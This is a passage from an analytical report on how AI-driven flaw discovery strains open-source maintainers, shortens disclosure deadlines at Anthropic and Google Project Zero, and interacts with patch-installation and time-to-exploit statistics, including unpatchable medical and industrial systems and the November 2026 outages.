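The older figures for serious flaws also cannot show whether repair has sped up. In May, Anthropic counted 75 patches for 530 high- and critical-severity flaws, or 14%, whereas the 12.4% in November covers flaws of every severity, including minor ones that a busy maintainer might sensibly postpone. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Most of the 530 had no patch yet, so that average presumably reflects the quickest repairs and would rise as slower ones came in.

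### Why volunteers fall behind

Large companies have coped better, and Mosk found no slowdown in their repairs. They mostly repair their own code, and their paid staff can ask the person who found a flaw what it does. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

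A volunteer has to check whether a stranger's report is true before deciding what to do about it. AI has made this harder by producing both more false reports and more correct ones. Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of the network program HAProxy, said his team had been getting two or three reports a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). Over the following year this rose to perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. By April 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers.

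A correct report creates more work than a false one, which can be closed once someone has understood it. Somebody has to write a patch for the real flaw, test it and support the users who install it. This is why better AI models haven't relieved maintainers. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they had far too little capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly to give them time to design patches.

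Duplicate reports add to the load. In May Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that maintainers spent their time forwarding messages and explaining that they had fixed a flaw weeks before. Torvalds also warned that small teams could burn out when people sent a report and then ignored questions about it, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. He still called the surge in reports "short-term pain", because each flaw found and fixed makes the software better.

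Other projects have seen similar increases. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source cloud software, issued 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. It also cites the security company Endor Labs, which found that fewer than 5% of several thousand recently validated open-source flaws had patches. That figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's 12%, because it includes flaws that developers have had little time to fix.

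By November Torvalds was more hopeful, but he had seen a sign of a peak in only one weekly test version of the kernel, Linux 7.4-rc2. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that even this version was large, partly because it contained code he had left out of the previous one. Many companies pay people to work on Linux, so a decline there would not mean that a library with one unpaid maintainer had caught up.

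### AI-written patches

If models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, one remedy is to have models write the patches too. Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password-manager company 1Password, tested this in its study FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"). The group had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six published flaws, then graded each patch.

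Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed the head of the lab about the study's design. The researchers chose severe flaws that defenders would want to fix quickly. They also chose flaws less than two months old, because a model's training data may include the official patch for an older flaw, which the model could then repeat. Earlier studies often used flaws six to eighteen months old, so they may have overstated how well models repair new ones.

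On average, only 26% of the patches were clean, meaning they removed the flaw without causing another problem. According to Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through*, 49.3% left an attacker at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% stopped the attack but changed what the program did, and a small number introduced a new flaw.

An incomplete patch may be worse than none. The maintainer closes the report and users install the update, but an attacker who studies the change can see that it doesn't fully work. A patch that changes the program's behaviour helps attackers less, but users may remove it when something they rely on stops working.

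The models' success depended heavily on the guidance that came with the request. They succeeded 65% of the time with correct guidance on how to fix the flaw, 50.4% with no guidance, and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The models followed bad hints that human developers tend to notice as they work through the code.

If these figures use the same measure of success as the 26%, they can average to it only if roughly 70% to 78% of the patches came from requests with wrong guidance. The 26% would then mostly describe how the models perform when misled. A maintainer who gives no hint should expect about half the patches to work, and one who understands the flaw should expect about two thirds. Both rates are too low to release patches without review. Six flaws is a small sample, however many patches the models wrote for each, and both companies have since released stronger models.

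Each clean patch cost about $6.74, including the failed attempts. Writing patches is therefore cheap, and most of the effort goes into finding out which ones work. Attaching an AI-written patch to a report helps a maintainer who can test it thoroughly, but gives a maintainer with no time for testing one more thing to check.

Results from real projects are more favourable. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes many AI-assisted fixes in Linux 7.4-rc2. In BPF, one area of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Experienced maintainers had already accepted these fixes, so they don't show how many attempts were rejected or how long the checking took. But they are good evidence that AI can take over a large part of repair where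 enough skilled people remain to review it, which is not the case in many small projects.

### Why private reports may not stay private

The time between a private report and publication, often called an embargo, protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. For most of the history of coordinated disclosure, it was reasonable to expect that they wouldn't. Finding a subtle flaw took weeks of skilled work, so two people seldom found the same one within a few months.

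Different researchers now often find the same flaw. The Linux kernel's documentation warns that when a flaw is found with AI, several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. Tarreau began to see duplicate reports daily, which had never happened before. Anthropic also reports more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate. All of this evidence comes from people who reported what they found. Attackers with similar models could presumably find the same flaws, but they have no reason to tell anyone.

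If an attacker has a 5% chance each month of independently finding a given flaw (an invented figure), the chance of finding it during a three-month embargo is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to 66%. Releasing a patch after one month would cut it to 30%.

Attackers may also learn of a flaw from its repair. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described how somebody began probing his website for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security fix for discussion (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Projects normally discuss such a fix for a few days and can reasonably take a week or two to release it.

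Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from only a rough description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that he could have exploited it "well before the public patch was available". A maintainer might therefore reveal a flaw without publishing any code, for instance by asking a colleague about it in an open chat room.

The ten-minute figure refers to probes, not successful attacks, and Madhavapeddy doesn't report that anyone got in. He also knows the software extremely well, which may have helped him direct the agents. His experiment still matters to the choice between refusing and patching because, during an embargo, users have no patch to install and depend on attackers not finding the flaw. A model that refuses to search for it could delay an attacker, but the attacker can try several models. According to a reader's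 comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy was using both Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is from a Chinese AI company.

Some disclosure practices deliberately give small hints about a flaw. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Attackers learn almost nothing from this about a product as large as an operating system, since they can already assume it has unpatched flaws. They could learn more about a small program, because a model can search all of its code in an afternoon.

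### Shorter deadlines

Google and Anthropic both responded in November by shortening the time a reported flaw stays private. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Google's Project Zero would replace its "90 + 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. Project Zero will now publish flaws a fixed number of days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists. The period is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

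From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension on request if the maintainer is making progress.

The table applies each rule to the hospital example, assuming that the flaw is serious and nobody works faster. The researcher reports the flaw on 4 June, the company releases the patch on 14 July and the hospital installs it on 18 August.

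| Rule | Full details become public | What this means for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 28 August | Already patched for 10 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027, with extension | 13 August | Exposed for 5 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027, without extension | 4 July | Exposed for 45 days, the first 10 with no patch available |
| Project Zero, old "90 + 30" rule | 13 August | Exposed for 5 days |
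| Project Zero, 90 days | 2 September | Already patched for 15 days |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 3 August | Exposed for 15 days |
| Project Zero, 30 days | 4 July | Exposed for 45 days, the first 10 with no patch available |

For now, Project Zero's new rule gives this hospital more time than the old rule did. Under the old rule, Project Zero published the technical details sooner if the patch came early. Now the publication date is fixed, so every day the company saves in writing the patch gives users another day to install it, and vendors have a better reason to hurry.

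A shorter deadline doesn't protect anyone unless it leads to a faster patch. If the patch still takes 40 days, publishing after 30 lets any attacker use the flaw for ten days, when previously only those who had found it themselves could. Silvanovich reports that vendors feared this harm. They also warned that vendors might fix minor flaws that had a deadline before serious ones that didn't, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is lowering the limit in steps to give vendors time to improve.

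Silvanovich argues that keeping a flaw's details secret for 30 days after a patch is no longer useful, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Anthropic partly disagrees, since it still withholds full details for 30 days. Even if Silvanovich is right about skilled attackers, the delay may hinder less capable ones, but users shouldn't treat it as a reason to put off installing the patch.

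Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix serious flaws, whereas Project Zero sets one deadline for all the flaws it reports, because severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much damage a flaw can cause, so a volunteer who can repair only one of two flaws this month should choose the worse one. Anthropic's deadlines at least encourage that choice. Project Zero needs this distinction less because it reports only flaws with a substantial security impact.

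Volunteer maintainers will probably find the new limits hardest to meet. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, then publish details of the flaw when time runs out. In November, 28.5% of its reports had no acknowledgement. If the same share went unanswered under the new rules, details of some unpatched flaws would become public after only 30 or 45 days. Anthropic promises to include a patch or another way to limit the harm where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update.

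The shorter limits don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those findings.

### Alternatives to the embargo

Some people who handle reports for open-source projects would go further. A post on the oss-sec mailing list in April suggested that projects assume others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with an AI model, and stop handling such flaws in private. It argued partly that AI companies train new models on users' conversations, which could pass a flaw on to later users. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the traffic it retains from its most capable models. But the proposal doesn't depend on that argument, because two people can find the same flaw by asking the same model to search the same code.

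Working in public would also save effort. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that private handling is "bursting at the seams". More people can help with an open report, and people who find the same flaw later can see that somebody has already reported it. But attackers can read the report too. Openness is probably the better choice for a minor flaw that many people have already reported, but for a serious flaw that only one of the strongest models can find, it would give up the lead that restricted access was meant to provide.

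Madhavapeddy's proposals would instead give attackers less time to use a hint. According to the comment on Schneier's post, he suggests that projects develop fixes in private, release updates continuously and use virtual patching, in which a service between the internet and the program blocks attacks on a flaw before the program is fixed. Larger organisations are already speeding up their releases. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week cycle for updating its stable releases.

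Projects without staff need people as well as new rules. On 25 June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that it will also provide one standard disclosure process, so that maintainers no longer have to deal with different rules from each finder. According to Resilient Cyber, Akrites plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important software that nobody maintains any more. Changing the length of the embargo would not help with such software, because there is nobody to receive the report.

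## How quickly patches are installed, and how quickly attackers act

A patch protects a system only after the owner installs it. Its release can leave slow owners worse off, because it also shows attackers where the flaw is.

### What a patch tells attackers

An attacker can compare a program before and after an update to work out which mistake the update corrects. This takes more skill when the software is not open source, because the attacker has to compare the files that users download instead of reading the published code changes. Researchers call a flaw that already has a public patch an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

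Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI for this comparison. They think attackers may find it easier to have a model analyse patches, announcements and demonstration exploits than to search for new flaws (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent discovered. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven days.

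Attackers who already know of a flaw keep exploiting it after the patch comes out, and others join them. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents inside a company, before patches existed. Three more groups exploited the flaws after Microsoft released patches (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Cisco Talos saw the first attack a day before Microsoft's advisory, and most of the incidents it handled came within the next ten days (Al Bawaba's *Cisco Talos Report*).

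### How long installation takes

Patch latency varies too much between systems for one number to describe it well. Suppose an organisation has ten servers. It patches nine of them after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 60 and 200 days, and never patches the tenth. The median is only 9 days, and 70% of the servers are patched by day 28. The other three form the long tail, and an attacker who needs only one way in will look for those.

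The best-known figures come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. It tracks flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has confirmed attackers have used. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

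If organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of the flaws, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs. It also counts from when an organisation detected the flaw on its systems, so it can miss time between the patch's release and that detection.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) counts each flaw on each machine as one instance and tracks it from the day CISA lists the flaw. In 2025, 35% of instances were still unrepaired after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being repaired soon.

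Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because Abbasi measures the time to patch each machine and Verizon the time to patch all of them. An organisation that patches most of its machines in the first fortnight and the last one on day 43 has a short median per machine, but takes 43 days to repair the flaw fully. The longer figure is more relevant to an attacker scanning the whole network.

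The median was 9 days, the same as the year before, so people were working just as quickly but had more to do. Over four yearly reports, the number of instances linked to CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. Qualys concludes that manual patching has reached its limit, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools that automate repair. But Verizon's researchers also wrote that organisations often have more flaws than they have time to patch.

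All these figures are from 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and before the number of disclosed flaws doubled. Some large companies have since bought more capacity to patch. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, but the hospital in the earlier example can't do that.

### Who has to do the installing

Verizon's and Qualys's figures describe organisations that manage their own machines. They don't apply to software that someone else updates.

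When a cloud company patches a service it runs, every customer gets the repair without doing anything. A browser normally downloads its own updates, and the user only has to restart it. For company servers, an administrator has to learn of the patch, find the affected machines, check that the update doesn't break other programs, and choose a time when the servers can go down. Routers and other network devices need the same attention but are easier to forget, because nobody sits in front of them.

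Automatic updates still depend on how quickly the vendor ships them. In the Firefox case that Epoch AI reported, the fixes were public before the updates were, so users could not have closed that gap by restarting their browsers sooner.

Many of the flaws that attackers use are in systems whose owners must install updates themselves. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, found that a third of newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, the programs behind many websites. Many of these were in add-ons for one such system, WordPress. Network equipment accounts for about 27% of flaws in the part of CISA's list that Cisco Talos examined. Slow patching may partly explain why attackers use these flaws, but the systems also face the internet, where any attacker can reach them.

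### How long attackers take

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the most quoted average for time to exploit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of minus 7 days in 2025. Mandiant's figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023.

VulnCheck, by contrast, found a median time to exploitation of 80 days among 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 reports much faster attacks for the third quarter. It found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*) and that high-severity flaws were exploited in three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity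 Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

| Who measured | When the clock starts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | January to June 2026 | Median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | July to September 2026 | 71% within a week |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different flaws. Google's team counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days that year, roughly 70% of Google's total. VulnCheck counted almost 900 exploited flaws that year, including old ones that attackers had only just started using. In its latest figures, 11% of the flaws had been public for more than four years before anyone reported an attack.

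### How an average can be negative

Mandiant counts from the patch's release, so an attack that comes first has a negative number. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, the first 60 days before its patch, the second 10 days before, and the others 5, 10 and 20 days after. The mean is

(−60 − 10 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 5 = −7 days.

Three of the five patches came out before the attacks, and the median attack came 5 days after the patch. One long-running zero-day pulled the mean down to minus 7 days, so an administrator can't conclude from the mean that patching is useless, or that a typical attack comes a week before the patch.

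We also can't tell from a falling mean what changed. Attackers may have become faster at exploiting patched flaws, zero-days may have gone unnoticed for longer, or a larger share of the flaws may have been zero-days. The number of zero-days can't fully explain the drop, because Google's count fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 while the mean went from 5 days to minus 1.

VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the speed-up was mostly among flaws that attackers took up after the first month. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the end of the first month barely changed, from about 38% to 39%. The share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, while the share first attacked in the following month rose.

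### What these averages leave out

These figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVE records. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 14 of every 1,000 published flaws, about 3 of them by the day of publication, 2 more within a month and 9 later. The other 986 have no time-to-exploit value, so the average excludes them.

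Nearly all patches could wait a month without harm, so the three-day figure for attackers does not make every patch an emergency. But nobody knows on the first day which 14 flaws matter. A flaw that gives control of a machine facing the internet is much more likely than most to be one of them.

Some attacks are also missing from the data or have the wrong date, and late detection makes attackers look slower than they are. According to an older Google Cloud analysis, first exploitation dates often stay private, and in some cases attacks probably took place before researchers recorded any.

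Studying recent flaws causes the opposite error. A study of flaws disclosed this quarter can find only the quick attacks, because the slow ones haven't happened yet. If Rapid7 looked mainly at new flaws, that would help explain why it found that 71% of exploitation started within a week, while VulnCheck found that less than 40% started within a month.

### Patching and attacks on one time axis

How long a system is exposed to a known attack depends on both distributions. If the patch comes out on the day of disclosure, the system is exposed for *L* − *T* days, where *L* is the patch latency and *T* is the time to exploit, or not at all if that number is negative. The hospital took 35 days to install its patch. If attackers had started four days after disclosure, as they did with BeyondTrust's software, the hospital would have been exposed for 31 days. If they had started after 80 days, it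 would not have been exposed.

The table shows VulnCheck's attack times alongside Qualys's repair data. The 88% is the share of instances still unpatched when CISA listed the flaw, since organisations had already patched 12.1%.

| Time | Exploited flaws already in use by attackers | Instances still unpatched | A system patched at about this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 23% | 88% | A cloud service whose operator patches at release |
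| About four weeks | 39% | 35% | The hospital, a week later |
| One year | 70% | Near 9% | A server or router that staff had forgotten |

The table measures attack times from publication of the CVE record but repair times from CISA's listing, which may come later. The two dates were the same for 29% of the 2026 flaws on CISA's list. For the rest, owners took longer to patch after publication than the table suggests. The table also counts a flaw as attacked once anyone has been attacked through it, although a given hospital may not become a target for months, if ever.

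Even with those errors, the table shows three situations. Attackers use 23% of exploited flaws by the day of publication, so even the fastest owners can't patch before the first attack, and only a refusal or a compensating control can help. Attackers first use the next 16% within a month, so the result depends on whether the owner takes days or weeks to install the patch. They first use the remaining 61% after more than a month, when most owners have had time to patch.

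An owner who speeds up from a year to five weeks therefore patches roughly another 30% of exploited flaws before attackers use them. Going from five weeks to the same day adds about 17%. On VulnCheck's figures, speeding up the slowest owners helps more than making a competent team faster. On Rapid7's figures, much of the benefit would come from patching within the first week, and if AI lets more attackers work from patches, exploitation will shift toward that earlier pattern.

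CISA's list offers a more direct check, because it includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it. In 2025, organisations had patched 12.1% of instances of these flaws by the time CISA confirmed the attacks, down from 16.6% in 2024. The share fell even though organisations patched 30% more instances in advance. Some teams do much better by acting on signs that attackers will want a flaw, before CISA lists it.

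### Do more discovered flaws mean more attacks?

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the count of over 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 to VulnCheck, which had 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Anthropic's findings account for only 442 of the records, about 0.5%.

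Cisco Talos argues that attacks have not doubled along with disclosures, as they should have if attackers used a fixed share of all flaws. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) compares disclosures with additions to CISA's list and concludes that there is no "zero-day apocalypse right now". By the end of September, disclosures were up 105% on a year earlier and additions to the list were up 37%. The list had grown by 30% the year before, so the increase was only a little faster. Of the new flaws on the list, 29% were added on the day they were published, two percentage points more than in 2025.

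Microsoft's monthly releases show the same gap on a larger scale. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 advisories in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). But those exploitation counts date from around the time of release, before attackers had been able to study the patches.

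VulnCheck reaches a similar conclusion from its own, longer list. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help, or 1.3%, almost the same as the rate for all flaws. That fits Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms held steady.

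Google reports a larger increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives monthly averages of 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, a rise of about 70%, though the article's subtitle puts it at almost 100%.

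| Source | Comparison | Rise in disclosed flaws | Rise in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | To end of September 2026, against a year earlier | 105% | 37% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | 45% | 10% |
| Google | Exploited: monthly average for January to August 2026, against 2025. Disclosed: August, against January | 113% | About 70% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the periods and the lists differ. CISA's list is also far from complete. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against them, but only 12 of those had been added to CISA's list. Still, the number of exploited flaws rose in all three sets of data, though more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws.

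Google and Talos disagree more about how much attacks have grown than about the kind of attack. In Google's count, exploited zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, while exploited flaws that already had patches rose from roughly 2.5 a month to 7. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws after disclosure. Rosendahl, who is much calmer about the trend, also finds that a third of the flaws on CISA's list date from 2025 or earlier, and blames uninstalled patches. Some of those flaws may be only a few months old, since one from December 2025 would count.

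More discovery has therefore not produced a proportional rise in exploited flaws, but it's too early to rule one out, because most of the flaws that VulnCheck saw exploited had been public for over a month, and many of this year's 100,000 came out in the autumn. Even if the share of flaws exploited stays at 1.4%, doubling the total would double the number that attackers use.

These lists count exploited flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw adds one to the total whether it affects a single embassy or ten thousand websites. Verizon found that exploited flaws started 31% of the breaches it studied between October 2024 and November 2025. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that this made them the most common way in for the first time, ahead of stolen passwords. This was before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Rapid7 found AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026,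 although an investigator may not be able to tell whether a model helped to write an exploit.

The growth in Google's figures is mainly in flaws that already have patches, which matters for the choice between refusing and patching. Attackers don't need a model capable of discovering zero-days to exploit these flaws, but they do need a system whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

### Fixes that never reach a release

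Sometimes an owner installs every update promptly and still has a flaw that the developers fixed long ago. Most open-source projects keep a main branch, the copy of the code where new work goes, and publish releases from it. Developers usually repair a flaw in the main branch first and then have to copy the change into each release they still support, which is called backporting. If they forget, they leave what Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls a backport gap.

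In the hospital example, the file-sharing company finished its patch on 9 July and released it on the 14th. If it had added the patch to the main branch but left it out of the release, the hospital would have installed the new version on 18 August and remained as vulnerable as before. A check for the latest version would have found nothing wrong, and the hospital's patch latency would have looked reasonable.

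Attackers have an easier time than with an ordinary unknown flaw, because the fix is in the project's public history. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi explains that developers generally know when they are fixing a security flaw, and that the note attached to the change often cites the number of its security advisory. Those references helped him find the most serious cases, and an attacker could search for them too.

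He blames the gaps on how projects organise their work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so somebody has to decide where each fix should go. Automating the job takes skill and time, which small teams tend to spend on new features. Some projects never use their label for changes that need backporting, and others have automation that doesn't work properly.

Nisimi now runs an automated search across open-source projects and says it has returned thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular software. That is one researcher's count, and a release that lacks a fix isn't always open to attack. The older version may lack the faulty feature, or its maintainers may have fixed the problem in another way. Someone has to check each case, which adds to the work of overstretched maintainers.

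A backport gap, where a fix is in the main branch but missing from the release, takes less work to check than most reported flaws, since the flaw is already confirmed and a patch exists. A project can also look for these gaps itself by comparing the main branch with the release before publishing. A model that refused to make this comparison would hinder the project's check, while an attacker could still read the history by hand or use an open model. Users have no update to install until the maintainers publish a corrected release.

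## Systems that cannot be patched quickly or safely

The hospital that took 35 days to install an update could probably do it in five with more staff. The strongest argument against relying on patching is that some other machines would stay vulnerable however many people worked on them, either because installing the patch means stopping something that has to keep running or because no one will ever release a patch.

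### Machines that wait years for a patch

A controller in a power station or chemical plant starts pumps and opens valves. Operators often have to stop the process before they can change the controller's software, and a plant that runs continuously stops only on planned dates. American nuclear reactors, for example, normally shut down to refuel every 18 to 24 months. If operators could change a controller only then, they would have to wait 17 to 23 months to install a patch released a month after a shutdown.

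Operators have good reason to be careful with updates. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

The maker of a medical device has to show that the device is still safe after a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't normally review changes that only strengthen security, so the legal obstacle is smaller than people sometimes claim. But the maker still has to test the patch on each model, and a hospital that alters a scanner without the maker's approval takes on the risk.

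Even an approved patch can be hard to install. In August 2017 the FDA announced an update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, because a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed them. Each patient had to visit a clinic, where the update took about three minutes. In earlier updates of this kind, 0.003% of devices had stopped working altogether, a rate that would mean about 14 failures among the 465,000. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so a doctor could reasonably advise some patients to wait.

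When a maker ends support for a product, it normally stops writing patches, even for serious flaws. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and most organisations that still use it have to pay for further updates. Many organisations keep an old system because an expensive machine works only with it.

However, people sometimes overstate the role of unsupported software. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft released an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. But Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack.

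Some embedded devices (products with a computer inside, such as cameras, routers and door locks) cannot receive updates. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine.

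The library now has a patch, but the patch doesn't fix devices that contain a copy of the old code. Each maker has to build the corrected library into its product's software, and the product has to be able to receive the update. A flaw can therefore appear as patched in a tally of open-source repairs while many devices still have it.

Refusals can't protect unpatchable devices for long. Open models trail closed ones by only about half a year, whereas a camera may stay in use for ten years. A refusal gives the owner of such a device a few months to replace it or cut it off from attackers.

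### Which November outages came from patches

Owners who can patch fast may break something by doing so. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple, and press reports linked them to rushed patching. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what each organisation had said about the cause and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching only for the NSA.

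| Organisation | Date | Reported cause | Was it a security patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A defect introduced in July, exposed by heavy load | Not established |
| FAA | 13 November | Work on new cables and a router overloaded an older network | No, an equipment upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A "software bug" in the bank's own hardware systems | Not established |
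| NSA | 17 November | Patches for flaws in PHP, a common programming language | Yes |
| Apple | 17 November | An "internal update" | Not established |

*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of trouble on the network that the agency's staff use for classified messages. The NSA spoke only of "scheduled routine maintenance", as Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that some systems had failed to come back up after patching.

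It's less clear that the NSA was in a hurry. On 23 October, 25 days before the outage, a headline listed by Hendrix and Faler already described a "global security scramble" over the PHP flaws. The network may also have been fragile. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites one person who said it had been unstable for weeks. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) notes that nobody had said whether AI or a person found the flaw. The case is therefore good evidence that a patch can take down an important network, but weak evidence about AI or haste.

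The claim about the other outages rests on general statements. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying that company patches were at times "creating short-term disruption". The experts it interviewed thought a link between the patches and the outages was likely. But Vasant Dhar of New York University complains in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything". Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, a category far broader than security patches.

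Several outages in a week can also happen by chance. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, logged 6.4 million US outage reports that week. Its research chief still saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

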